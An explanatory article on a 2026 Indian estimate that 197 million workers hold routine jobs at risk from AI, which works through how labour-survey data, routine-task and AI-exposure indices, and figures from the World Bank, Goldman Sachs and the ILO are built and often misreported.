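# The estimate that 197 million Indian workers hold routine jobs at risk from AI

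## What the study reported and what its figures count

In October 2026, a study from India estimated that about 197 million workers in the country have jobs that involve a good deal of routine work, the repetitive, rule-following kind that economists have long thought easiest to automate. That is about one in three of India's workers, who number a little over 600 million. The estimate added to an ongoing debate about how artificial intelligence will affect India's unusual labour market. Close to half of the country's workers farm, most work for themselves or by the day, and only a small minority hold the office and software jobs that today's AI affects most directly.

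Pudhari News reported on the study in Marathi on 12 October, in *AI Impact on Jobs* (2026), under a headline that the jobs of 19.7 crore (197 million) workers were in danger. The outlet tagged the story with the Great Lakes Institute, a business school in Chennai, and with Vidya Mahambare, Vivek Jadhav and Vishnu Venugopalan, who appear to be the researchers. Two other figures have circulated with the 197 million: 46 million workers who could benefit from AI, and 11.4% of the workforce who face substitution risk, the chance that AI does enough of a job to reduce demand for the people who hold it.

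Much about the study remains unconfirmed, including those two smaller figures, its form of publication, the year of its data, its scores for occupations, its cut-offs, its treatment of farm work and its results for individual states. Even so, simple arithmetic shows that the three numbers cannot all measure the same thing.

### From a household survey to a headcount

Estimates of this kind usually start from the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), India's official household survey of employment. The National Statistics Office has run it since 2017 and redesigned it in 2025 with a bigger sample and monthly results. Interviewers visit a sample of homes, ask what each member does for a living and record the answer as a numeric code.

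Who counts as a worker depends on which of the survey's measures is used. Under "usual status", a person is a worker if work took up most of the past year, or if they worked at least 30 days on the side. Under the weekly measure, one hour of work on any of the past seven days is enough. A woman who helps with the harvest for six weeks and keeps house for the rest of the year is a worker by the yearly measure but, in most weeks, not by the weekly one. Many people in India are in her position, so the choice of measure can change a count of routine jobs, whatever is assumed about AI.

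The survey also measures shares more reliably than totals. In the round that ran from July 2023 to June 2024, 43.7% of people of all ages were working. In a population of about 1.4 billion, that is a workforce of roughly 610 million. But the population figure is a projection, because India last completed a census in 2011. A 1% error in it would change the count of 197 million by about two million, which is tolerable. The occupation codes and the way analysts use them create larger uncertainties.

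The codes come from India's National Classification of Occupations (NCO-2015), which follows the international classification, ISCO-08. Each added digit narrows the description. Code 4 covers clerks, 42 covers clerks who deal with customers, and 422 covers those who give customers information. The PLFS stops at three digits, which leaves about 130 groups for the whole economy. Group 422 includes call-centre agents, hotel receptionists and people who conduct survey interviews. A chatbot can do a fair amount of a call-centre agent's work but is much less useful to a hotel guest who is locked out of his room. At three digits, all of these workers get the same score.

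An analyst scores each occupational group by how routine its tasks are or how exposed they are to AI. The scores often come from another country's research, which the analyst applies using a crosswalk, a table that matches one country's occupation codes to another's. The analyst then picks a cut-off and counts everyone in the groups above it.

The total depends on the choice of cut-off, because each group of workers is counted either whole or not at all. If a hypothetical group of 12 million workers scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.50 would include all of them and a cut-off of 0.55 would include none. India's workforce is concentrated in a few very large groups (farmers, farm labourers, building labourers, shopkeepers), so moving the cut-off can change the national total by tens of millions.

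*Which jobs are at risk from AI?*, a commentary from the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, a think tank in Delhi, examines a dashboard that scores American occupations for AI exposure. Among other criticisms, it argues that a single average for an occupation hides tasks that AI may affect quite differently. A group with a middling score could consist of people who all do somewhat routine work, or it could be split between half who do only routine work and half who do almost none, and the total would be the same.

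*GenAI and the Future of Work in India* (Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta, 2025) is a published example of the general approach. It applies scores from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labour agency, to the PLFS for 2023–24 and sorts occupations into manual work, work that AI could augment and work that it could automate. Each occupation in such a scheme belongs to only one category, so the categories' shares add up to the whole workforce. A count of routine-heavy jobs can't be added to the other two figures in this way, because a routine job could fall into any of the categories.

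### Routine, exposed, replaceable

A routine task follows explicit, repeated steps. It can be manual, like sewing the same seam all day, or cognitive, like copying figures from invoices into a ledger. A job is routine-heavy when such tasks make up a large part of it, and how large again depends on the chosen cut-off.

This measure does not take AI into account. An analyst with the right survey could have counted India's routine-heavy jobs in 1990, and the result would have described the work people did then, regardless of what computers could do. Calling these jobs "at risk from AI" requires the further claim that AI replaces routine work. That claim has a serious theory behind it and faces serious objections, but it is about technology, so a count of jobs cannot establish it.

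The term becomes even looser in translation. The summary that Pudhari News ran with its story describes the 197 million as existing jobs in the country that include *dainandin* tasks, before discussing what AI might do to them in future. The Marathi word means daily or everyday, whereas economists use "routine" for work that follows a set procedure. A village doctor sees patients every day and a farmer decides every day whether to irrigate, but neither is following a set procedure. Since nearly every job includes some daily task, a reader who took the summary literally could fairly wonder why the figure was only 197 million.

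Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. It describes potential, so an occupation can be highly exposed even in a place where nobody uses AI yet. Most recent measures of exposure cover generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech, and leave out robots. The sewing-machine operator therefore scores high on routine and low on exposure. A schoolteacher may score low on routine, because few lessons follow a script, and high on exposure, because lesson plans, worksheets and marking are all text.

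High exposure shows where AI may touch workflows first, as CSEP put it, but not whether AI will replace workers, assist them, change their duties or create new demand for what they produce. Researchers therefore also assess how much exposed jobs still need a person. They use "substitution risk" for work that needs a person less, and "augmentation" or "complementarity" when AI raises the output of workers who keep their jobs.

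The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* lists software developers, call-centre agents, accountants and proofreaders as having high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. Lawyers, teachers, architects and research managers are just as exposed, but the bank's economists class theirs as jobs in which AI and the person work well together. The jobs in the first group are mostly skilled, and a software developer's work is hardly routine in the way a seamstress's is. "Replaceable by AI" and "routine" therefore describe different groups of workers.

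The split is also less clear-cut than the labels make it look, because it depends on customer demand as well as on tasks. Suppose AI doubles the work each clerk can do at a bookkeeping firm with ten clerks, and the firm passes on the saving by halving its price. If customers then buy 50% more bookkeeping, the firm needs seven or eight clerks, and AI has substituted for two or three. If they buy twice as much, it still needs ten. If volume triples because small shops that never kept proper accounts start buying bookkeeping, it needs fifteen. The tasks, the software and the exposure score are the same in all three cases. A substitution figure for a whole country therefore depends on an assumption about demand, usually that it stays roughly where it was.

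One survey can produce three different numbers. Suppose an economy has 10 million sewing-machine operators, 2 million data-entry clerks and 8 million teachers. The operators and clerks hold routine-heavy jobs, and together they are 12 million workers, or 60%. Only the clerks do routine work that generative AI can take over, so 2 million workers, or 10%, are at risk of substitution. The teachers, who make up 40%, stand to gain from AI. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures, but if it reported that AI threatens 60% of workers, it would be wrongly counting the operators as at risk.

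### What the three figures can have in common

The claim that 197 million Indian workers hold routine jobs at risk from AI seems to conflate two groups, the 197 million in routine-heavy jobs and the 11.4% at risk of substitution. If these were the same people, India would need a workforce of 1.73 billion, which is more than its entire population. The group at risk of substitution must therefore be much smaller than 197 million, whatever base the researchers used.

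How much smaller depends on the base. The table below calculates the three figures for a range of plausible workforces and for non-farm workers alone. The last row assumes a workforce of 600 million with 46% in agriculture, the PLFS share for 2023–24.

| Workforce assumed | 197 million as a share | 46 million as a share | 11.4% as a headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 36% | 8% | 63 million |
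| 600 million | 33% | 8% | 68 million |
| 650 million | 30% | 7% | 74 million |
| 324 million (non-farm only) | 61% | 14% | 37 million |

The estimates change little across the first three rows. A third of workers hold routine-heavy jobs, about one in twelve could gain from AI, and about 70 million face substitution risk. The results depend more on whether the researchers counted agriculture, which can't be determined from the 197 million figure alone. If they left it out, three in five of the remaining workers hold routine-heavy jobs, and the substitution group shrinks to 37 million. If they included it, a large part of the 197 million may be people who weed, transplant and harvest by hand, work that a language model does not threaten.

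In a workforce of 600 million, at least 129 million of the 197 million people in routine-heavy jobs, about two-thirds, are outside the group at substitution risk. This minimum assumes that all 68 million workers at substitution risk also hold routine-heavy jobs, which is the assumption most favorable to the headline. If some of them do non-routine work, as software developers do, the number outside the group is larger.

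If the three groups share no members, they total 311 million workers, and 289 million workers belong to none of them. If the two smaller groups sit wholly inside the largest, 403 million belong to none. So between roughly half and two-thirds of India's workforce falls outside all three groups. A job can fall outside them because AI cannot do it or because it just missed a cut-off, so being outside them does not show that a job is safe from AI.

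The choice of base also affects comparisons between studies. Rediff's *How Generative AI Will Reshape India's Job Market* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could substitute for up to 12% of India's non-farm workers. That estimate agrees with the Great Lakes figure of 11.4% only if the Great Lakes figure also leaves out farming. Applied to 324 million non-farm workers, 12% is 39 million people, whereas 11.4% of all 600 million workers is 68 million.

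The two estimates differ more on the gains. Goldman Sachs expects AI to complement 42–48% of non-farm workers, about four for each one at risk. The Great Lakes figures put 46 million workers in line to benefit and 68 million at risk of substitution, out of 600 million. Both groups of economists were looking at the same country and technology, so they probably defined "benefit" differently rather than disagreeing this much about AI's effects. For instance, one may have counted anyone whose work AI could speed up a little, and the other only those whose work it could change a lot.

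### What the words "at risk" add

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, distinguishes four levels that public debate often conflates: the task, the job, the occupation and the labour-market outcome. These distinctions help explain how the count became the headline. AI may automate a task without ending the job, depending on what else the job involves. An occupation may shrink, depending on how many employers make the same change and how demand responds. The effect on employment and pay then depends on where the workers go next.

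The 197 million figure is a total across occupations, based on the tasks they involve. To establish that these jobs are in danger, someone would also have to show that a machine can do the routine tasks, that it costs less than an Indian worker, that employers will buy it, and that they will then want fewer workers. In a garment workshop that pays low wages, the cost of the machine alone could delay automation for years.

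None of the three figures, as reported, is a forecast of job losses. A forecast would need a date, which these lack, and an estimate of how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new jobs will appear meanwhile. The 46 million is not a prediction of who will benefit, either. It counts people whose work AI could improve, many of whom may never get the tools or the training. Eleven days later, another news site, Makhana Mornings, published *India’s AI skills challenge looks different across cities and villages* (2026), which cautioned that the occupational study it covered "maps differences, not actual AI use or future layoffs." The same caution would apply to most research of this type.

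In 2017 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published an estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They meant that computers could technically do the work over some unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, and they did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Much of the press coverage missed this distinction. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026), in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, written for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, cite this episode as a warning for low- and middle-income countries, because what followed the early automation estimates was much more uneven than the estimates had implied.

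The headline writer is not solely to blame, because researchers throughout this literature also use the phrase "at risk." It can mean to an economist that a job has features that make automation possible, and to a clerk that she may lose her job. The confusion is worse with large numbers, and the broadest measure always gives the largest one. Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026) reported a World Bank estimate that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries as a group, far below the one in three that the 197 million represents. The 11.4% figure, which is alarming enough at roughly 68 million people, is the reported figure closest in meaning to "jobs in danger" and would have suited a headline about that better.

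## The view that routine work puts many workers at risk

A count of routine jobs is still a fair warning if machines tend to take over routine work. In 2003, the American economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published the best-known argument that they do. They reasoned that computers of that period, which followed instructions, could take over a task only if a programmer could write it down as a complete set of steps. A programmer could do this for adding up a column of figures, but not for calming an angry customer or carrying a sofa up a narrow staircase, because people who do these things well can't fully explain how they do them.

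In the economists' model, a firm's output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters in production. Because the formula adds routine labour and computers together, a unit of one replaces a unit of the other exactly. No firm will then pay a worker more for a routine task than a computer costs to do it, so pay for routine work falls along with the price of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so cheaper computing makes an hour of it more valuable.

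Routine workers in the model are harmed by lower pay if they stay or by being forced into other work if they leave, but none become unemployed. Press reports about jobs "at risk" rarely mention this.

Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the idea by matching US government descriptions of occupations to employment records from 1960 to 1998. Industries that computerised faster also moved away from routine tasks faster, and the same shift occurred within individual occupations.

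The argument should matter more in poorer countries, where people do more routine work. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023) found in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs* that developing countries use both routine cognitive and routine manual tasks more intensively than rich ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* put routine-intensive occupations at 44% of employment in the average low- or middle-income country in 2012, down from 50% in 2000.

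The same report gives examples of large offices that automated. Pakistan's central bank made 3,000 of its 12,000 employees redundant, most of them low-skilled, and used the savings to raise the salaries of those who stayed. At the Indonesian Treasury, an electronic budget system changed the jobs of around 5,000 of the 8,000 people who had been processing payments.

Neither office needed the latest AI. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. In lower-middle-income countries, the group that includes India, simple rule-based software was the main way to automate about 40% of the tasks the model classed as exposed, compared with about 25% in rich countries. The model classed clerical work as exposed even in poor countries. These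 are a model's judgements, but they improved predictions of firms' actual technology use in most of the countries that the researchers held back for testing.

If the judgements are roughly right, a study of AI alone will miss much of the automation that Indian clerks face. The phrase "at risk from AI" would also mislabel much of the risk, since some of the software could be twenty years old.

### Scoring how routine a job is

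Autor returned to the subject in 2013 with another economist, David Dorn, and their routine task intensity index (RTI) became a standard tool. For each occupation, it is

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

where each term is the natural logarithm of a score for how much of that kind of task the job involves. "Abstract" covers planning, analysis and managing people. "Manual" has a narrower meaning than usual: physical work in which the worker has to keep adapting to the surroundings, like driving through traffic. Repetitive handwork counts as routine.

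The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing-machine operator | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.08 − 0.69 − 0 = 1.39 |
| Electrician | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.39 − 1.79 − 1.10 = −1.50 |

The operator's job is far more routine-intensive than the electrician's. Zero has no special meaning here, because researchers use the index to rank occupations.

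A job can rank as routine on this index because it has many routine steps or because it involves hardly any planning or analysis. If the operator's routine score were halved to 4 and her abstract score to 0.5, her index would still be 1.39. Tens of millions of Indians do labouring jobs that involve hardly any planning or analysis, so an analyst who applied the index mechanically could count many of them as routine workers even if their work isn't very repetitive.

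Autor and Dorn ranked American occupations by the index and called the top third, measured by employment, routine-intensive. A third of American workers therefore held routine-intensive jobs in 1980 by definition. The 197 million are also about a third of India's workers. The cut-off behind the Indian figure is unknown, so this may well be a coincidence. But if the researchers used the same convention, the share would have been a third in any country.

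Autor and Dorn used the index to find a pattern that economists call job polarization, in which employment grew among the best-paid and worst-paid jobs while the middle shrank. American clerks and machine operators had mostly earned middling wages. In areas that started out with a lot of routine work, employers took up computers faster, and less-educated workers moved in larger numbers into services such as cleaning, catering and care.

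### Is India's middle shrinking?

If machines are replacing routine workers in India, something similar should be visible there. *India's Jobs in Transition* (2026), a discussion paper released in July by the Isaac Centre for Public Policy at Ashoka University, looks for it by comparing the PLFS for 2018–19 with the survey for 2025. The paper covers people aged 15 to 59 and uses the weekly measure of work. The survey's occupation codes changed between those years, so the paper uses its own mapping from the old codes to the new ones.

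Outside farming, the number of wage workers rose by 38 million over the period, and the number of self-employed workers rose by nearly 24 million. The next table shows where some of the wage jobs appeared.

| Non-farm wage workers | Increase, 2018–19 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mining and construction labourers | 14.8 million |
| Cleaners, helpers and food preparation assistants | 4.7 million |
| Manufacturing labourers | 3.4 million |
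| Police, security guards and other protective workers | 2.9 million |
| Business, financial and sales professionals | 2.7 million |
| Software, database and network professionals | 2.4 million |
| Industrial supervisors and technicians | 1.8 million |
| Office clerks and clerical support workers | 1.7–1.8 million |
| Electrical and electronic installers and repairers | 1.1 million |
| Keyboard operators, including data-entry clerks and typists | 0.7 million |

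To test for polarization, the economists ranked occupations by their workers' schooling in 2018–19 and, separately, by their pay. They then plotted each occupation's change in employment share against its rank. Both plots have a lopsided U shape, because employment shares rose steeply among the least-skilled occupations, rose modestly among the most skilled and did not grow in between.

This is the best Indian evidence for the routine view, but it is weaker than it looks. Mining and construction labourers account for nearly two-fifths of new wage jobs, and a building boom would produce the left side of that U without automation. The U also depends on how the economists define skill. When they grouped occupations by India's official skill levels, medium-skill and high-skill wage jobs each grew by 8.5 to 9 million. The number of typists and data-entry clerks, who do the most routine office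 work, also grew. Automation may have slowed that growth, but the survey can't show how many there would have been without it.

The test also leaves out the self-employed, for whom the occupation codes are less reliable. The number of self-employed "managers" fell by about 18 million, while the number of self-employed service and sales workers rose by about 18 million. According to the Isaac Centre for Public Policy, many people who run small businesses alone most likely kept the same work but were given a new occupation code.

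A more awkward problem is that routine jobs rank lower by skill in India than they did in the United States. American routine jobs were in the middle, so automating them reduced the share of mid-skilled work. In India, jobs contain fewer routine tasks the more skill they require, according to earlier research that the Ashoka economists cite. The most routine jobs are therefore the least skilled, and those grew fastest. GlobalDev, a blog about development research, describes the same pattern of skill and routine work in Latin America. High-routine occupations there did lose employment share, though not pay, and the researchers found no polarization.

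Whether the Indian U supports the theory depends on whether construction labour is routine work. If it is, employers hired millions more people for routine work during seven years when machines were supposedly replacing it. If it isn't, the U fits the theory, but the count of routine jobs must exclude one of the country's largest occupations.

### The claim that automation threatens 69% of Indian jobs

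An earlier estimate was larger than 197 million. For ten years, Indian newspapers have reported that automation threatens 69% of the country's jobs, which would be over 400 million people in today's workforce.

The figure goes back to a chart in the World Bank's 2016 report, which covers about forty countries, including India. The chart used data from Frey and Osborne, whose work also produced the 47% estimate for the United States. They first labelled 70 American occupations by hand, based on whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks if enough data were available. For example, they marked data-entry keyers as automatable and clergy as not. An algorithm then learned which job traits went with each label and gave all 702 occupations on their list a probability of automation. Jobs that required originality and attention to other people's needs tended to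 get low probabilities.

Frey and Osborne meant to cover more than routine work, because they thought machine learning had made computers capable of many non-routine tasks. The 69% is therefore not a count of routine jobs, although people often cite it as one.

The bank's team applied the American probabilities to each country's mix of occupations, weighting them by employment. This assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere as in the United States, which *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022) describes as potentially problematic. The method also produces an average probability. If half of a country's workers have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the average is 70%, but only half the workers are in jobs above 0.7, the level Frey and Osborne called high risk.

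This distinction soon disappeared. *Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, 2016), a report produced with the bank Citi, credited the World Bank for the 69% figure for India but labelled the numbers as the share of employment at "high risk".

The original chart also had a second, lower set of values that allowed for the slower spread of technology in poorer countries. The 69% figure does not include that adjustment. Near the chart, the World Bank wrote that most developing countries need not worry about large net job losses in the short term, because wages were low and firms adopted technology slowly. The ranking is also a reason for caution, since Ethiopia, one of the world's poorest countries, was at 85%, while the mostly rich members of the OECD averaged 57%.

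Few people had heard of the prediction that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India until 3 October 2016, when the World Bank's president, Kim, mentioned it in a speech in Washington. In *The World Bank Group's Mission to End Extreme Poverty*, Kim (2016) said the research was "based on World Bank data" and followed the figure with "If this is true". The press mostly dropped the condition. Business Today's *Automation threatens 69 per cent jobs in India* (2016) attributed the finding to the World Bank in its headline. Swarajya's staff wrote in *Automation Will Rob India Of 69 Per Cent Of Jobs* that, if the bank was right, India "will lose" those jobs.

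In a 2025 opinion piece in The Times of India, *Can India turn AI threat into its next IT boom?*, the chairperson of the company Quess Corp said the International Labour Organization had warned that AI and automation put nearly 70% of Indian jobs at high risk. The chairperson gave no reference. The figure is probably the World Bank's, and if so, the probabilities behind it date from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released.

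*Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019), a paper for a commission at Oxford, argued that further attempts to quantify exposure to automation held little promise and that researchers should instead study the wider effects of technology on developing economies.

India gained about 62 million non-farm workers between 2018–19 and 2025. The 69% estimate came with no date, so this growth doesn't refute it, but it is also hard to say what evidence could.

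### Cost, speed and reach

Even if the routine-task theory is right, routine work puts Indian workers at risk only if machines will cost less than their wages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sewing robot costs 1.5 million rupees and replaces two operators who earn 15,000 rupees a month each. The factory saves 360,000 rupees a year, so the robot takes more than four years to pay for itself, before electricity, repairs and interest. If wages were three times as high, it would take less than a year and a half.

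Low wages have slowed automation before. Frey and colleagues cite research showing that cotton producers in the 18th century at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were high relative to the cost of machines. They concluded that automating many jobs in developing countries was not yet economic, but noted that robots were quickly getting cheaper. Citi's analysts put the payback period for an industrial robot in China at under two years. Low pay protects clerks less than machinists, because a firm can copy software to another desk for almost nothing.

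Workers can cope with the loss of routine jobs much more easily if it happens slowly. Over thirty years, older workers can retire and younger ones can train for other work. New technologies now arrive faster than they used to. Steam and motor ships took 131 years to reach Indonesia after Britain adopted them, while the computer took 11 years to get from the United States to Vietnam. But according to the same research, also cited by Frey and colleagues, the gap has grown between rich and poor countries in how widely people use a technology after it arrives.

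Routine employment can rise even as machines spread. In China, the share of workers in routine occupations rose from 19% to 27% between 2000 and 2010, which the World Bank attributed to the mechanisation of farming. Close to half of India's workers still farm, so the same could happen there if factories hire the farm workers that machines replace.

Whether routine work can be automated also depends on the workplace. Garg and colleagues estimated that the share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In their model's explanations for its classifications, automation was more feasible where firms had machinery, digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where the work relied on local knowledge and trust. A bank clerk in Mumbai already works with digital records. A clerk at a wholesale market may keep accounts in a notebook and know from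 experience which traders pay their debts. Both could have the same occupation code, but software can't do much for the market until someone enters the accounts into a computer.

Physical work is harder to automate. Tasks that a machine would have to do physically made up only about 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries, compared with about 25% in rich ones. The view that routine work puts people at risk applies to the manual workers among the 197 million only if robots cost less than their labour.

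## The view that AI reaches few Indian jobs

If robots cost too much to replace India's manual workers, the main threat left is generative AI, which can draft a farmer's loan application but can't plant rice or do other manual work. Economists who expect AI to reach few Indian jobs begin their argument with the large number of Indians who do manual work.

The economist Kaibalyapati Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, matched three sets of AI exposure scores to the 2025 PLFS. The paper is mainly about caste differences among graduates, but it also gives nationally weighted averages for 449,041 employed people aged 15 to 65. Of these, 54.8% worked in farming or in "elementary" occupations, the official term for simple, mostly physical jobs such as carrying bricks, picking crops and cleaning. These jobs have essentially no exposure on any of the three measures. Many of the rest also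 work with their hands, as tailors, masons, drivers and machine operators.

Mishra standardised the scores so that the average across India's 130 occupation groups, counting each group equally, is zero. The average Indian worker scores between 0.53 and 0.69 standard deviations below zero, depending on the measure, because so many people work in the least exposed groups.

India's exposure to AI is low mainly because a much larger share of its people farm than in rich countries, not because of poor internet access. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) estimated that about 32% of employment in high-income countries is exposed to generative AI, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. Farming had minimal exposure in rich and poor countries alike, because even farmers with good internet access, such as those in France, still have to harvest their crops.

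### How researchers score exposure

Much of this debate draws on the three measures that Mishra used, each of which is based on different source material. The examples below apply each measure to an accounts clerk and a farm labourer, using invented scores.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the first measure in 2021. They began with abilities. A US government database called O*NET lists 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and stamina, and rates how much each occupation needs them. The researchers chose ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and asked people in an online survey how closely each application related to each ability. Adding up the answers gave every ability an exposure score, A. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

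Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

where L is the level of the ability that the occupation needs, I is how important the ability is to it, and Σ means adding up over all 52 abilities.

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with a score of 6 and stamina with a score of 1. If the weight L × I is 9 for comprehension and 1 for stamina in the clerk's job, the clerk scores (54 + 1) / 10 = 5.5. With the weights reversed, the labourer scores 1.5, which means the labourer's job overlaps less with what AI does.

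Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues, who first released their measure in 2023, scored tasks instead of abilities. O*NET also lists what people in each occupation do. For each task, human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They put tasks into three classes: those a language model could speed up this much by itself, those for which it would need extra software, and those it could not speed up enough. The version of the score that most researchers use, called β, is

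β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 is the share of tasks in the first class and E2 the share in the second. If the clerk has ten tasks, four in the first class, four in the second and two in the third, her β is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The labourer's is zero, or very slightly more if he has to write down his hours.

If the clerk's ten tasks take equal time and AI exactly halves the time for eight of them, she saves 40% of her working day, not the 60% that a score of 0.6 might suggest. She saves that much only once the extra software exists. A task that AI speeds up by a third adds nothing to the score.

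The International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish research institute, NASK, built the third measure in 2025. They used nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national list of occupations, which maps directly onto the international codes that India's list also follows. They scored how feasible it is to automate each task by combining a survey of 1,640 workers, experts' checks and the output of an AI model. They then calculated each occupation's average task score and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary among its tasks.

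The spread matters because two jobs with the same average can have different prospects. A job with four tasks that score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has the same average, 0.5, as one with tasks that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. In the second job, AI could take over half the tasks and leave the worker with two that it can barely do. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research in which demand for labour fell as average exposure rose but increased with the spread, which gives some support for treating the second job as safer.

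The index uses both numbers to sort occupations into six categories. Two of them, "not exposed" and "minimal exposure", cover most manual work, including the labourer's. The other four are called Gradients 1 to 4. Gradient 1 contains jobs with low average exposure that varies widely between tasks, and Gradient 4 contains jobs, many of them clerical, in which nearly all tasks are highly exposed. Researchers usually treat Gradients 3 and 4 as jobs that AI is more likely to automate, and Gradients 1 and 2 as jobs that it is more likely to assist with.

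Across India's occupation groups, Mishra found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two American measures and of 0.81 to 0.83 between each of them and the ILO's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement doesn't establish that the measures are accurate, because all three depend on people or models judging written descriptions of work and could share mistakes. Whether foreign descriptions fit Indian office jobs is a serious question, but it hardly matters for farm labour, since no plausible rewording of the tasks would let a chatbot do them.

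### What the 4% counts

The most widely repeated figure in India is that AI threatens only about 4% of the country's jobs. It comes from remarks that Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the World Bank Group, made in October 2026 at the Indian launch of the bank's annual report on development. According to Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026), Mishra said slightly more than 4% of Indian jobs were at risk of disruption, compared with a share in the mid-teens in most developed economies.

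A day later, a headline in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) attributed to the World Bank a finding that AI *had affected* 4% of jobs in India, which would mean it had already affected roughly 24 million people. The executive director had used the number to describe what could happen.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) uses a third wording, describing 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, and 14.2% in high-income countries, as "amenable to automation" by generative AI. The remark is very probably based on these numbers. But the 4.5% is an average for a large group of countries, and the news report of the remark gives no separate source for India.

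The World Bank took its exposure data from Gmyrek and colleagues, who used the ILO index, and it treats the highly exposed jobs as the ones open to automation. The economist Mishra applied the same index to Indian survey data and found that an average of 3.8% of employment falls in Gradients 3 and 4. Mishra's 3.8% and the World Bank's 4.5% are close partly because they share an index. Their agreement is decent evidence that India's mix of occupations resembles that of other developing countries, but not that the index is right about which jobs AI can do.

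The 3.8% is also an approximation, because the ILO scores detailed occupations with four-digit codes but the PLFS records only three digits. Mishra gave each three-digit group the fraction of its detailed occupations that fall in the top two gradients. If a group contains four detailed occupations and one of them is in Gradient 3, each worker in the group counts as a quarter of a highly exposed worker. This works well if workers are spread evenly over the four occupations, but if nearly all of them are in the exposed one, the true share is much higher than a quarter.

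With that caution, 3.8% of a workforce of 600 million is about 23 million people. Even if all of them held routine-heavy jobs, they would be only about 12% of the 197 million. Among graduates, however, the high-exposure share is 16.6%, more than four times the national average, even though 18% of employed graduates do farm or elementary work.

Whether AI reaches few jobs depends on what counts as reaching one. The World Bank estimates that AI could complement another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. Adding the two groups gives 20.7%, or about one job in five that generative AI could substantially affect. That is still a minority, but much more than one in twenty-five. The low figure is good evidence against the claim that AI will replace most Indian workers, but a poor estimate of how many will ever have a use for it.

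### Converting Goldman Sachs's estimate

Goldman Sachs's economists appear to be much more worried. IANS's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (2026) reported in July that they estimated generative AI could perform 9–17% of the tasks that India's non-farm workers do, depending on how complex a task it can handle. They estimated that 8–12% of jobs were at meaningful risk of substitution, with clerical support jobs most at risk, and expected AI to complement 42–48%.

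The range of 8–12% is two to three times the World Bank's figure, but it leaves out farming, so the two have different bases. If no farm worker is at risk of substitution, the conversion is simple:

share of all workers = share of non-farm workers × (1 − farm share)

The PLFS put agriculture at about 46% of employment in 2023–24, which leaves 54% outside it. Multiplying Goldman's range of 8% to 12% by 0.54 gives 4.3% to 6.5% of total employment. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, again using a workforce of 600 million.

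| Goldman Sachs estimate | Non-farm workforce | Whole workforce | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could perform | 9–17% | 4.9–9.2% | – |
| Jobs at substitution risk | 8–12% | 4.3–6.5% | 26–39 million |
| Jobs AI could complement | 42–48% | 23–26% | 136–156 million |

The first row also depends on the assumptions that AI can perform no farm tasks and that a farm worker does as much work as anyone else. Many Indians farm for only part of the year, so the true range for tasks is probably a little higher.

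Most of the disagreement with the World Bank disappears. Goldman's lower figure becomes 4.3%, close to the bank's 4.5%, and the upper figure is two percentage points above it. The remaining difference could easily come from how each team decided that a job was at risk. Goldman's economists also share the bank's view of how India compares with other countries. Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026) reported that they think India may lose fewer jobs to AI than other countries because physical work is less exposed.

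The assumed farm share changes the estimate only modestly. Goldman's range for substitution becomes 4.8–7.2% if 40% of workers are in farming and 4.0–6.0% if 50% are. Mishra's 54.8% would be the wrong share to use because it includes building labourers, cleaners and other elementary workers who are already in Goldman's non-farm base.

If the 11.4% linked to the Great Lakes Institute also leaves out farming, it equals 6.2% of the whole workforce, just inside Goldman's range. If it covers all workers, it is nearly twice the top of that range. The closer match makes the non-farm reading somewhat more likely, but researchers who used different scores or a looser cut-off could also have got a figure twice as large as Goldman's.

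### Robots, better models and lost exports

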